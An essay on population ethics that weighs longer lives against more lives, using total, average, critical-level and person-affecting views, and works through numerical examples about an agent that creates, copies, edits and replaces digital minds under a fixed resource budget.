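In *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, Walker (2007) answers Singer on utilitarian grounds. He argues that people are on average happiest late in life, and that there is no reason to expect longer lives to change this. He also makes an argument that he called "survival of the happiest" in his earlier essay: happier people are more likely to choose longer lives, so the drug would raise total happiness by keeping them alive longer.

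According to Blackford's *Double your life span* (2007), the studies Walker used show a U-shaped curve, with happiness lowest in the late thirties or early forties. Lewis cites studies from 2008 and 2010 for a U-shaped or fairly level curve, and one from 2012 that disputes the U shape. This evidence counts against Singer's assumption that people in their sixties and seventies are less happy than the young. It is much weaker evidence about people of 150, as Walker concedes by calling his claim an extrapolation. The 2010 study also compares different people at different ages, so it can't separate the effect of ageing from that of belonging to a particular generation.

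Walker's second reply also weakens his first. If unhappy people tend to die earlier, the old will be happier on average than the young even if nobody becomes happier with age. The agent could use a rise of this kind to choose which minds to keep, but it doesn't show that another year makes any of them happier.

The selection argument still has some force against Singer's numbers. Suppose the people who take the drug are one point happier than average at every age. Their later years are then worth 5 instead of 4, the same as an average newcomer's years, so any initial drawback to starting a new life makes extension better. But an agent that creates minds can copy its happiest one instead of waiting for another happy mind to appear, and selection would then support replacement as much as extension.

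Walker also argues that long lives allow greater achievement. Einstein published general relativity at 36, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in his early forties. If everyone had died at 30, they would probably have produced neither result. With centuries to live, people could master many more fields. If achievement is part of welfare, later years might therefore be better than earlier ones.

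Walker accepts that people with short lives may achieve more per year, because they have less time to waste. He thinks this doesn't matter, since long-lived people would still achieve more over their lifetimes. Comparing lifetime achievement makes sense when judging one person's life, but on the total view, what matters is achievement per unit of resources. If two lives of 75 years contain more achievement between them than one life of 150, the two short lives are better unless the extra resources needed to start a second life outweigh the difference. Long lives would be better for projects that nobody can finish in 75 years or hand over to someone else, but it isn't clear how many of those there are.

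### Boredom in very long lives

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that a life can be too long. His 1973 essay on "the Makropulos case" is named after Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought that any immortal human would face the same problem. *Living Longer, Living Better* (2022), a bioethics handout from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, summarises his reasoning as a conflict between constancy and variety, in which an endless life can't for ever stay both constant enough for me to recognise it as mine and varied enough to be worth living.

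On the total view, the two halves of this dilemma lead to different policies. If a mind keeps its character and becomes bored, its welfare falls, and the agent should replace it if its welfare drops below the average that new lives would give. The mind would reach that point long before it was as miserable as Makropulos. If the mind instead changes so much that it is in effect someone else, it may stay happy. Williams thought this gave the original person little reason to want the future, but the total is the same whoever enjoys the welfare. The agent would then have a fresh mind without using the resources needed to start a new one.

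Williams's argument is about immortality, so it doesn't show how soon boredom would set in. According to *Considerable Life Extension versus Immortality*, many philosophers use eternal life to judge long but finite lives, since it is the extreme case of life extension. The agent can't use that method to choose a lifespan, because the choice depends on how quickly welfare falls over the first few centuries. Lewis thinks an immortal might get bored, but he is fairly confident that he could keep himself interested for a couple of thousand years.

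His own, more modest case for declining welfare is that people do what they value most first, and have to spend later years on things that matter less to them. This is plausible for one-off experiences such as seeing a famous city, but many pleasures don't run out. Someone who loves gardening at 40 may love it just as much at 400, and may be better at it. The CUHK handout similarly suggests that people could commit to projects with no time limit. If enough of life consists of such things, welfare will level off instead of falling towards zero, and a high start-up cost will then make indefinite life the best policy.

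*Aging research and population ethics* gives reasons for preferring many short lives and reasons for preferring fewer long ones. Life is fresh only in its early years, so many short lives probably contain more novelty than one long life. But a person who lives for a thousand years might build up knowledge and insight that nobody can reach in a normal lifespan, and might have experiences that depend on them. According to the paper, we would need to know what a thousand-year-old mind is like before we could settle the matter. Blackford doubts that freshness makes the early years better, because knowing what you are doing also has considerable value.

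Temkin (2008) also discusses Williams's worries in *Is living longer living better?* and concludes that we should prefer continuing reproduction to immortality. In *The ethics case for longevity science*, Han and de Magalhães (2026) deny that boredom is a decisive objection to longer lives. They argue largely from autonomy and from the claim that existing people have priority over possible people. The total view doesn't give existing people that priority, so for an agent that holds it, boredom matters to the extent that it lowers welfare.

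### Copying and refreshing digital minds

Digital minds could have very low start-up costs. Training the first one may be expensive, but the agent pays for it only once. If training costs $K$ units and each copy then costs $F$, total welfare is

$$(R - K)\,\frac{U(T)}{F + cT}.$$

Training leaves fewer units for lives, but it doesn't change the best lifespan, which depends on the resources needed to start one more copy. Those could be tiny, since a copy can take over the hardware of the mind it replaces. If starting a copy took the same resources as running it for one second, the best lifespan in the declining example would be about 31 hours. Copying also weakens Lewis's answer to Logan's sprint, because a copied adult doesn't need another childhood.

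The agent should be wary of the 31-hour figure, because it gains very little by making lives so short. In the example, 31-hour lives yield almost 1 unit of welfare per unit of resources, and ten-year lives yield 0.975. If friendships and long projects made the longer lives even 3% better, ten years would beat 31 hours. Copying therefore favours short lives when welfare declines, but a small mistake about what makes a life good could change the best lifespan from 31 hours to ten years.

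The agent would also have to copy the right version of a mind. If a mind is bored because it remembers doing everything before, a copy with the same memories will be just as bored. Replacement gives a fresh start only if the agent saved a version from before the decline began and starts each new mind from that version.

Reducing the resources needed to run a mind has the opposite effect and lengthens the best lifespan, because that lifespan depends on the ratio of start-up resources to a year's running resources. If $F$ is 20 and running a mind takes a fifth of a unit a year instead of one unit, starting a mind takes as much as running one for 100 years, and the best lifespan rises from 72 years to 124. If hardware improvements reduce the resources for starting and running a mind by the same proportion, the best lifespan doesn't change.

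The agent might also be able to stop welfare from declining by editing the mind, for example by removing some memories or restoring its capacity for surprise. Suppose an edit takes 5 units of resources and returns the mind's yearly welfare to 1, after which it declines again. Replacing $F$ with 5 in the earlier formula shows that the agent should edit the mind every 40 years. This yields 0.8 units of welfare per unit of resources, not counting the resources used to start the mind. Replacing minds that each take 20 units to start yields only 0.64, so over a long enough period the agent should keep a few minds and edit them. But if copying reduces the resources needed to start a mind to 1 unit, replacing each mind every 19 years yields 0.90, so replacement is better. When both methods restore welfare equally well, the agent should choose the one that uses fewer resources.

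An edit that permanently prevented the decline would strengthen the case for extending lives. Welfare would then be constant, so if starting a mind used any resources, the fewest, longest lives would produce the most total welfare. Copying that used fewer resources would reduce the advantage of long lives without reversing it, and if copying used none, the agent would be indifferent between longer lives and more minds.

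Restoring a saved version of a mind on the same hardware may take fewer resources than any other way of refreshing it. An engineer could describe this as making the old mind young again, or as deleting it and starting a copy. Welfare and resource use are the same under either description, so on the total view, the agent has no reason to care which is correct.

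## Average and critical-level views

In Arrhenius's pure case, the average view gives the agent a reason to prefer longer lives to more lives, but the total view does not. If a 100-year life has a welfare of $w$, the average is $w$ under replacement and $2w$ under extension, so extension is better. The critical-level view also favours extension, but for a different reason. The average and critical-level views may both require the agent not to create a happy mind, even when creating it would take nothing from anyone.

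### The average view and the 1,000 units

When the 100 existing minds share the 1,000 units equally, their average welfare is 2.303. If the agent adds one more mind and shares the units equally among 101, the average falls to 2.293. Each additional mind lowers it further, so the agent adds no one.

If the agent had started with no minds, it would have created exactly one, because a single mind with all 1,000 units has a welfare of 6.91 and a second would bring the average down to 6.21. The agent can't reach that higher average by deleting 99 of the existing minds. Those minds have already lived, so they still count towards the average, and deletion only makes their lives worse.

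This depends on averaging over everyone who ever lives. An agent that maximised average welfare at each moment would have a reason to get rid of its less happy minds. Suppose ten minds are each halfway through a 100-year life. Five have a welfare of 8 a year and five have 4, so the average at that moment is 6. If the agent lets the less happy five die, the average among the survivors is 8. But the average over whole lives falls. If everyone lives to 100, five lives have a total welfare of 800 and five have 400, for an average of 600. If the less happy five die at 50, they have only 200 each, and the average is 500.

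The two averages can also diverge when nobody dies early. In his post for IEET, Blackford observes that Singer's drug would lower average happiness at any given moment while giving the typical person a better life. The average over all lives is the more defensible measure, and it is the one in the formula $\bar u$. An agent maximising it could still let a mind die early if others would gain more from that mind's resources than the mind would lose, because the average and total views agree when the number of lives is fixed.

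### When the average view favours more minds

The average view limits the number of minds only when new minds would be worse off than the average. Suppose 100 minds have a welfare of 2 each, and the agent can add minds with a welfare of 10 without taking anything from the first 100. Adding 900 of them raises the average to 9.2, and adding another 9,000 raises it to 9.92. Each new mind raises the average, so there is no number at which the agent should stop, but the gains soon become tiny because the average can never pass 10.

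In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and an agent can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if the agent can create more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average view, raising the existing people to 2 is better however many the agent could create, because adding people at 1.5 cannot raise the average above 1.5.

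### Blackford's case for fewer, more fortunate lives

Blackford supports his appeal to benevolence with a thought experiment about a god who is benevolent but not all-powerful. Blackford (2010), in *Bailey on the life extension debate*, quotes the journalist Ronald Bailey's summary of it. The god can create a world of one billion people with an average happiness of 6 out of 10, or a world of six billion with an average of 1.5. The larger world contains nine billion units of happiness and the smaller one six billion, so the total view favours the larger. Blackford expects a benevolent god to care about how well lives go, not how many there are, and so to choose the smaller world.

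Many people will agree with him about the god, but the case supports the average view less than it seems to. Bailey describes the people in the larger world as "fairly miserable", and it isn't obvious that a neutral life scores 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. If a neutral life scored above 0.6, the smaller world would have the larger total measured from neutral, and the total view would favour it too. A critical level above 0.6 gives the same result. We therefore can't use the thought experiment to decide which of the three views is right.

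Blackford is a pluralist who thinks people value many things, including art, wilderness and knowledge as well as happiness. He doesn't defend the average formula. His principle is that whatever lives come into being should go well, which he describes in the IEET post as producing "the most fortunate lives". This is enough for his own case, in which one policy gives everybody a longer and happier life, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should give one mind a welfare of 6.91 or 100 minds a welfare of 2.3 each. The average view favours the single mind, though a benevolent god might well disagree.

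### Objections to the average view

Kyllönen, in *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics*, repeats a general form of this worry. On the average view, one individual with a very good life would be better than a vast population whose members are slightly less happy. Someone who cares only about quality might accept that, but the same reasoning is harder to accept for bad lives. The average view implies that millions of people in torment would be better than one person living a life of constant torture, if each of the millions suffered very slightly less.

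On the average view, adding miserable lives can also count as an improvement. Suppose ten minds have a welfare of −10 each. If the agent adds 90 minds with a welfare of −5, the average rises from −10 to −5.5, although the original ten are no better off and 90 more minds have lives that are worse than nothing. Arrhenius treats implications of this kind as sufficient reason to set the average view aside. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, turn the objection into a requirement they call the negative expansion principle, under which adding a life that isn't worth living, without affecting anyone else, always makes things worse. The average view violates this principle whenever the average is below zero.

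When the average is high, the average view can require an agent to create one suffering mind if the only alternative is to create many minds with good lives. If 100 minds have a welfare of 10, adding one mind at −10 lowers the average to 9.80, while adding 100 minds at 5 lowers it to 7.5. These objections seem decisive to me against the average view as a complete theory, because the agent would be creating lives full of suffering for the sake of a statistic that nobody experiences.

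### Variable-value views and minds elsewhere

Variable-value views multiply average well-being by a function of population size that levels off. In the 1,000-unit example, if the multiplier is $N/(N+100)$, the agent should run about 116 minds, slightly more than on the average view. If the multiplier is $N/(N+1000)$, which levels off much later, the best number is about 278. As the levelling-off point moves further out, the best number approaches the total view's 368. The answer can therefore fall anywhere from 100 to 368, depending on which function someone chooses.

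Both kinds of view also depend on minds that the agent can't affect. Suppose $Z$ other minds exist whatever it does, with average welfare $c$. Adding $m$ minds with welfare $u$ changes the overall average by

$$\frac{m(u-c)}{Z+m}.$$

If $Z$ is far larger than $m$, the denominator hardly changes with the agent's choice, so the agent does best by maximising $m(u-c)$. This is the critical-level formula, with the critical level equal to the average welfare of everyone else. Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this result and show that variable-value views converge in the same way.

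A large background population can change which option is better on the average view. In the example with ten billion people, raising everyone from 1 to 2 was better than adding any number of new people at 1.5. If ten trillion other minds also exist with a welfare of 1, adding about 20 billion new people is enough to make that the better option. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which includes past people and animals, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. An agent with the average view would then behave much like one with a critical-level view, with the level set by the history of life on Earth. That level is unknown, but it could be negative if most animals' lives have been worse than neutral. The agent would then have a reason to create minds whose lives were slightly bad.

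### The critical-level view

Arrhenius applies the critical-level formula, $\sum(u_i - k)$, to the pure case. With $n$ standing for five billion lives, the value of replacement minus the value of extension is

$$2n(w-k) - n(2w-k) = -nk.$$

Total welfare is the same in both outcomes, but the agent subtracts $k$ for each life, and replacement involves $n$ more lives. Extension is therefore better by $nk$. The length of a life doesn't affect this calculation. As Arrhenius notes, people who lived for 100 years with twice the yearly welfare would do just as well as people who lived for 200. On this view, it is better to put a given amount of welfare into as few lives as possible, and extension is one way of doing so.

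In the 1,000-unit example, the agent should maximise

$$N\left(\ln\frac{1000}{N} - k\right).$$

Adding one more mind changes this by $\ln(1000/N) - k - 1$, so the agent should stop when each mind's welfare has fallen to $1+k$. Each mind then has $e^{1+k}$ units, compared with $e$ on the total view. The table gives the best number for an agent that starts with no minds.

| Critical level | Units per mind | Number of minds | Welfare each | Total welfare |
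|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total view) | 2.72 | 368 | 1.00 | 368 |
| 0.5 | 4.48 | 223 | 1.50 | 335 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 135 | 2.00 | 270 |
| 1.3 | 9.97 | 100 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 2 | 20.09 | 50 | 3.00 | 150 |

With 100 minds already in existence and a critical level of $k = 1$, the agent should add about 35 more. The well-being of each original mind would fall from 2.30 to 2.00, a much smaller loss than under the total view. If the critical level is above about 1.3, the agent should add nobody.

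The critical level also affects how long each mind should live. In the earlier example of declining welfare, the best lifespan on the total view was two years when the start-up cost $F$ was 0.01. Subtracting $k$ from each life's welfare changes the rule to

$$T = -F + \sqrt{F^2 + 400(F+k)},$$

and with $k = 10$ the best lifespan is 63 years. The critical level acts like a start-up cost that no improvement in technology can reduce. An agent with this view therefore won't shorten lives towards nothing just because copying is cheap. But it does need to know whether a mind that it pauses and restores from a copy counts as one life or two, since it has to subtract $k$ again for a second life.

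A positive critical level does not recommend killing people whose lifetime welfare is below it, as Blackorby and colleagues explain. Suppose the level is 2 and two people exist, with lifetime welfare of 4 and 1. The value is $(4-2)+(1-2)=1$. If someone ends the second person's life early and reduces their lifetime welfare to 0, the value falls to $(4-2)+(0-2)=0$, because the level is still subtracted for a person who has died. If only the first person exists, the value is 2, and adding a second person with a lifetime welfare of 1 would reduce it to 1. The agent should therefore not create the second person, but if that person already exists, it should not cut their life short. This works only if $u_i$ is the welfare of a whole life. An agent that subtracted $k$ every year would have a reason to end lives whose yearly welfare was below the level.

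### Why the level might be positive

John Broome defends a positive critical level in *Weighing Lives* (2004). He distinguishes the level at which a life is neutral for the person living it from the "neutral level for existence", at which the life's existence makes no difference to the value of the world. The two levels are the same on the total view, but Broome argues that the neutral level for existence is higher. His example is a couple who can either prolong their child's life or have another baby. Most people think the couple should prolong the child's life, even if total welfare would be the same either way. The critical-level view subtracts $k$ for the extra life, so it matches this judgement only if $k$ is positive.

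Arrhenius doubts that the example supports the view. He thinks people are responding to the fact that the existing child would be worse off without the extension, whereas the baby loses nothing by never existing. To test this, he changes the options. The couple can prolong their child's life and have a second child who dies young, or they can let the first child die young and have a second child who lives long. Both options contain one long life and one short one, so they are equally good on the critical-level view. Arrhenius expects most people to prefer prolonging the first child's life. He also cites the philosopher Krister Bykvist's suggestion that the original judgement may come from parents' special duties to their existing children. Both points weaken Broome's example considerably, because a critical level takes no account of who already exists.

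Broome himself isn't sure it would be better to give a 100-year-old another 100 years than to have a new person live for 100 years. Arrhenius replies that the theory leaves no room for such doubts, since it ranks one life of 1,000 years above two of 500 just as it ranks one of 200 above two of 100. This is right if yearly welfare stays constant, but the theory's preference for extending a life has a fixed size. With a welfare of 1 a year and $k = 10$, extension wins by 10 in both comparisons. A 10% drop in yearly welfare during the second century would cancel that advantage for the 200-year life, and a 2% drop after year 500 would cancel it for the 1,000-year life. For very long lives, the choice therefore depends almost entirely on how yearly welfare compares between the two options, which roughly fits Broome's doubt.

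Blackorby and colleagues argue for a positive critical level by proving that only critical-level theories with a fixed positive level, with or without extra weight for the worse off, meet six conditions. It must make no difference which person has which welfare, an outcome must be better if someone gains and nobody loses, and tiny changes in welfare must never cause sudden jumps in the ranking. The agent must be able to ignore anyone whose existence and welfare are the same in both outcomes. There must be at least one case in which adding a life at some level is neutral, and the theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion.

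The condition about ignoring unaffected lives rules out the average view and makes the critical level the same in every population. The last condition then requires that level to be positive. If it were zero or below, adding any life worth living would be an improvement, and the steps of the mere addition paradox would lead to the repugnant conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues deny that adding a happy life is always an improvement, arguing that people who never exist have no interests. That is a reason to deny that the extra life makes the world better, but it doesn't explain why a happy life below the critical level makes the world worse, which the theory also implies.

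### Arrhenius's objections

A very low critical level would meet the formal requirement but make little practical difference. If $k$ were 0.01, a population of ten billion people with a welfare of 100 would still be worse than one of a little over 100 trillion people with a welfare of 0.02. Avoiding results like this requires a high critical level, and the objections get stronger as the level rises.

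Arrhenius shows that the critical level must also be high to give the answer most people want in the couple's case, which is that they should not have a second baby. Suppose that without the baby, the existing child will have 80 very good years. With the baby, the baby will have 80 very good years and the first child only 41. If the critical level equals the welfare of 40 very good years, the baby adds 40 years' worth and the first child loses 39, so the couple should have the baby. Only a level above 41 years' worth reverses this result. But then adding a life of 40 very good years, whose only flaw is its length, makes the world worse.

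The preference for fewer lives applies to suffering too. If $k$ is 10, two minds with a welfare of −50 each have a combined value of −120, while one mind at −100 has a value of −110. The total suffering is the same, but it is better on this view for one mind to bear all of it. Even a single mind at −105 would be better than the pair. An agent with this view could choose to keep one mind in pain for twice as long instead of dividing the pain between two.

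Giving extra weight to the worse off can reverse this result. If a welfare of −50 counts as −75 and a welfare of −100 counts as −200, while the critical level still counts as 10, the pair has a value of −170 and the single mind −210. Arrhenius says in a note that such refinements don't affect his arguments, but they seem to affect this one if the extra weight is large enough to offset the deduction for a second life.

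Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't answer the objection Arrhenius considers decisive. Any life with welfare between zero and $k$ has negative value, and enough of these small negative values outweigh one large one. With $k = 10$, adding 100 minds with a welfare of 9 reduces the value of the world by 100, while adding one mind with a welfare of −80 reduces it by 90. The view therefore implies that it is better to add the mind in torment than the 100 happy ones, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

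If the critical level is 10, a million minds with a welfare of −1,000 have a total value of −1.01 billion, and slightly more than 1.01 billion minds with a welfare of 9 are worse. In general, for any population of lives with very negative welfare, however large it is and however badly it suffers, the theory ranks some population of lives worth living below it. This is the Very Sadistic Conclusion, and Arrhenius thinks it becomes utterly unacceptable if the critical level is above 40 very good years.

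An agent that can refuse to create either group will refuse, so it will not often have to choose between them. But it could face a similar choice. Suppose it had to divide its resources between preventing a software fault that would create one mind in agony and stopping a user from creating 100 mildly happy ones. On the critical-level view with $k = 10$, stopping the user would be more urgent.

### Ranges instead of a level

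One reply is to use a critical range, which makes adding a mildly happy life incommensurable with adding nobody, rather than worse. In *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, Gustafsson (2020) argues that critical-range utilitarianism can avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. But he accepts that the standard version still has the weaker sadistic implication that, for any population of bad lives, there is some population of good lives that is not better. He tries to remove this implication by adding a fourth category of value, "undistinguishedness", alongside good, bad and neutral.

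A range of critical levels is a problem for an agent because it leaves many choices open. On a standard version, one outcome is better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. In the 1,000-unit example, a range from 0 to 1 rules out fewer than about 135 minds and more than about 368. None of the remaining options is better than another, so the agent still needs some other way to choose.

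Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, show that the band of levels used in such a theory need not coincide with the set of welfare levels at which adding a life makes the new outcome incomparable with the old one. Their 2025 working paper, *Population ethics with thresholds*, keeps a single critical level but requires an outcome's advantage to reach a threshold before it counts as better, and the threshold depends on the difference in population size. That could stop the agent from changing the number of minds for a trivial gain, but someone would have to set a threshold for each possible difference in size.

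### Williamson's dilemma and artificial minds

Everything so far assumes one critical level for everybody. Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, argues that when a population contains several species, the view leads to unacceptable results whether the level is the same for all of them or differs between species.

If the critical level is the same for humans and other animals, and high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion for humans, even the happiest mouse would fall below it because mice live only a few years. Adding that mouse would therefore make the world worse. Williamson also notes that adding many humans with good lives just below the level could be worse than adding a smaller number of tortured animals.

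Suppose each species has its own critical level. Proposals usually set a higher level for humans, either because they live longer or because they can care about their own past and future. Cato and Ishida (2022) show in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels* that if the insects' level is zero, then for any population of very happy humans there is a better population of insects whose lives are barely worth living. A positive level for insects does little to avoid this. If the human level is 50 and the insect level is 1, a billion humans with a welfare of 100 are worse than slightly over five trillion insects with a welfare of 1.01. Williamson adds a "flipped" version, in which a single mayfly just above the mayfly level is better than a human civilisation just below the human level.

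Cato and Ishida question whether humans should have the higher level. They imagine a species like humans but with much weaker mental abilities. If that species had a lower level than humans, adding one of its members could improve the world while adding a human with the same welfare would make it worse, which they find implausible. But if humans had the lower level, adding one human with a life not worth living would be better than adding a large enough number of happy animals below the animals' level. They prove that a critical-level theory with different levels for the two species can avoid their formal version of the insect conclusion only by accepting this sadistic conclusion. They lean towards accepting it, and admit that this may be speciesist.

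They also describe a theory that escapes both results by ranking outcomes on the human population first, with animals counting only to break ties. This seems a serious drawback, because an agent that followed the theory would sacrifice any number of happy animals for the smallest improvement in the human total.

The dilemma is worse for artificial minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that biological minds are only a small part of the space of possible minds, so an agent would need critical levels for kinds of mind that have never existed. The agent would also decide which kinds to create. Suppose two designs get the same welfare from the same resources, but one belongs to a category with a critical level of 1 and the other to a category with a critical level of 0. In the 1,000-unit example, 135 minds of the first design have a value of 135, and 368 of the second have a value of 368. The agent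 would choose the second design and create more than twice as many minds, each with half the welfare, purely because someone had classified the designs differently.

A single level for all minds removes that problem, so it seems the better choice. But it rules out small or short-lived minds almost entirely. If $k$ is 10 and a good year is worth 1, a digital mind that runs happily for a month and then stops makes the world worse by nearly 10. A thousand of them would be about as bad as one mind with a lifetime welfare of −9,900. Williamson considers giving each individual its own level instead, but concludes that this is also unsustainable.

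Kyllönen proposes a "sufficientarian" theory in which each species has its own threshold for a flourishing life. A life below the threshold is bad, and a life above it has no positive value in itself. Large numbers of barely happy insects then can't outweigh anything, and neither can large numbers of sophisticated minds. The theory also includes a second threshold, the population size needed to support its members' flourishing. The agent has some reason to create new minds up to that size, and none beyond it. Critics object that two contented lizards would then be as good as billions of people whose lives were full of joy, and better if just one of those people fell slightly short of the human threshold. Kyllönen replies that the practical lesson is to help that one person, and that other values can enter the overall comparison.

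## Person-affecting views

The critical-level view ignores who already exists, which was its weakness when the couple had to choose between prolonging their child's life and having another child. Person-affecting views start from who exists. If the agent ends a mind after 100 years instead of 200, that mind loses a century, but nobody loses anything if the agent never starts a new mind.

Arrhenius quotes an argument from John Broome that existing can't be better for someone than not existing. If it were better, then not existing would have been worse for them. But if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley combines this conclusion with the claim that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person. Together they imply that adding a happy mind is not in itself an improvement.

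Many people also find the consequences of person-affecting views attractive. The total view required the original 100 minds to give up more than half their welfare for the sake of 268 newcomers, and a person-affecting view never requires this. Thornley describes a larger case in which the total view requires everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living to raise the chance of a very long and happy human future by less than one in a million. Critics of such demands often complain that the total view treats people as containers for welfare.

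An opposing intuition is that a new life would contain the same joy, knowledge and love that make existing lives valuable. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, thinks these two intuitions cancel out, so we have to use arguments to decide between them.

### Whose welfare counts

Suppose another operator will start 50 minds next week whatever the agent does. Presentism gives their well-being no weight because they don't exist yet. Necessitarianism counts it because they will exist under every option. In the 1,000-unit example, a presentist agent would give each of the 100 existing minds ten units and save none for the other 50. A necessitarian agent would give all 150 about 6.7 units each.

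If no other minds are already due to be created, the two views agree that all 1,000 units should go to the existing 100. Sharing with another 100 would cut the existing minds' combined welfare from 230 to 161, and the new minds' welfare would not count. In the pure case, both views rank extending an existing mind's life by one month above creating a new mind that would have a thousand good years.

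Actualism counts everyone who will in fact exist, so who counts depends on what the agent does. If it stays with 100 minds, only those minds count, and it was right not to create more because their total well-being is 230 instead of 161. If it creates the second 100, all 200 count, and it was right to create them because their total is 322 instead of 230, assuming that a mind that never exists contributes nothing. On this version of actualism, each choice is right if the agent makes it, which doesn't help an agent that is still deciding.

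Some person-affecting theories specify which choices are permissible instead of ranking outcomes. Thornley calls a theory "soft" if it permits the agent to create good enough lives even when doing so makes existing minds somewhat worse off, and "hard" if it forbids this. Neither kind ever requires the agent to create a happy mind. A soft theory would therefore allow the agent to stop at 100 minds or create more.

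The views also affect how much risk the agent should take. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines when to develop AI far more capable than humans if only existing people count. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose, for illustration, that each existing mind has 50 years left, and a gamble offers a 60% chance of 500 years and a 40% chance of immediate death. Taking the gamble raises each mind's expected remaining life from 50 years to 300. If the catastrophe would also prevent all later minds from existing, that loss doesn't enter the calculation.

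An agent that counts only the welfare of existing minds still has a reason to create new minds that benefit them. Suppose each new mind produces two units and the agent gives it 1.5. If the agent creates 100 new minds, the 100 existing minds share the surplus of 50 units, and the welfare of each rises from 2.30 to 2.35. The new minds have lives worth living, with a welfare of 0.41 each, but the agent creates them for their output. *person affecting views may be dominated (2019)* points out that the population whose welfare counts could also expand indefinitely if an existing mind could split in two and both resulting minds counted as people who exist whatever the agent chooses.

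### After a mind exists

Once the agent has created the 100 worker minds, they exist, so presentism gives their welfare full weight. The best way to divide the 1,200 units among the 200 minds is now six each, which gives every mind a welfare of 1.79. The agent would therefore abandon its plan to give the workers only 1.5 units each. The original minds, for whose benefit it created the workers, would end up well below the 2.30 they had at the start.

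Necessitarianism leads to the same reversal, because the workers, once created, will have existed whichever division the agent chooses next. An agent that foresees this can protect the original minds in two ways. It can decline to create the workers, or it can commit itself in advance to the unequal division. If it commits, it later carries out a policy that its own view ranks as worse. So these views can discourage the agent from creating even minds that would produce more than they use, because each new mind would soon have an equal claim on everything.

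The same applies to lifespan. If the agent creates a mind to finish a week's work, then at the end of the week that mind has as strong a claim to further life as any other. The fact that the agent had no obligation to create the mind doesn't allow the agent to treat it as replaceable.

### Comparativism

Arrhenius describes a more moderate view that he calls comparativism. It counts everybody's welfare, including that of newcomers, but also treats it as bad if someone is worse off than they could have been. He calls this shortfall a comparative harm. A mind can suffer such a harm only if it exists in both of the outcomes being compared.

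Lewis gives the view a formula. Let $u_i(X)$ be the welfare of mind $i$ in outcome $X$, and $u_i^*$ the most it has in any available outcome. Then

$$V(X) = \sum_i u_i(X) - c\sum_i \big(u_i^* - u_i(X)\big),$$

where both sums cover the minds that exist in $X$, and $c$ is the weight of comparative harm.

In the pure case, total welfare is $2nw$ under both policies. Replacement leaves each of the $n$ x-people with $w$ when they could have had $2w$, so its value is $2nw - cnw$. Extension harms nobody, so it is better by $cnw$. The argument also covers people who don't exist yet. Arrhenius imagines a woman who can implant either one or two embryos. If she implants two, each would probably become a person who lives for 100 years. If she implants only one, a new therapy would allow that person to live for 200. If total welfare is about the same, comparativism favours implanting one.

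Comparativism limits numbers less strictly than presentism does. Suppose the agent can either keep 100 minds at ten units each or run 200 at five. The first option has a value of 230.3. The second option's value is its total welfare of 321.9 minus $c$ times the original minds' loss of 69.3. With $c = 1$ this is 252.6, so the agent should create the newcomers, and it should refrain only if $c$ is above about 1.32. Comparativism rejects the strict person-affecting claim that creating happy minds is neutral, because adding a happy mind is always an improvement if it makes no other mind worse off and is itself as well off as it could have been.

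### Cycles and changing options

Arrhenius shows that applying comparativism in the obvious way, by comparing outcomes two at a time, produces a cycle. His case has three groups and three outcomes, each with a total welfare of 15.

| Outcome | x-people | y-people | z-people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | don't exist |
| B | don't exist | 10 | 5 |
| C | 5 | don't exist | 10 |

Only the y-people exist in both A and B, and they are better off in B. Likewise, C is better than B for the z-people, and A is better than C for the x-people. Therefore, B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C.

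Lewis shows that an agent reasoning this way could move step by step to an outcome that is worse for everyone in it. In his example, the agent values total welfare and adds a bonus for each unit gained by someone who exists in both outcomes being compared. The bonus is worth a tenth as much as a unit of total welfare.

| World | Person a | Person b | Person c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | – | 150 |
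| 2 | – | 70 | 79 | 149 |
| 3 | 49 | – | 99 | 148 |
| 4 | 99 | 48 | – | 147 |

Each step lowers total welfare by one unit, which counts as −10, but gives at least 20 units to the person who exists in both worlds. So every world seems better than the one before it. But world 4 contains the same two people as world 1, and both are worse off.

The formula above avoids cycles because it compares each mind's welfare with the best it could have had in any available outcome. In Arrhenius's three-outcome case, one group falls 5 short of its best in each outcome, so all three outcomes have a value of 10 with $c = 1$. But the formula also makes the value of an outcome depend on what else is available. In an example from Lewis, the agent can leave person a alone at 3, or add person b at 1 without affecting a. Adding b is better, by 4 to 3. If the agent could also have created b at 5, then creating b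 at 1 involves a harm of 4, which reduces its value to 0 and makes it worse than not creating b. Lewis finds this surprising but not a decisive objection, because many people think a prospective parent who could give a child a much better start by waiting shouldn't have the child now.

The effect is harder to accept in the 1,000-unit example. With $c = 1$, running 200 minds at five units each was better than running only the original 100. Suppose there is also a third option, which gives the original minds two units each and the newcomers eight. Its value is 116, so the agent will not choose it. But adding it means the newcomers could have had more than five units each, which lowers the value of the equal division from 252.6 to 205.6, and the agent should now create nobody.

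If the agent could give all 1,000 units to any one mind, every newcomer would have a possible welfare of 6.91. A newcomer with welfare $u$ would then add $u - (6.91 - u)$, which is positive only if $u$ is above about 3.45. This threshold works like a critical level, and an agent that started with no minds would create about 12. No existing mind would risk losing anything, so this limit does not come from the idea that made comparativism attractive.

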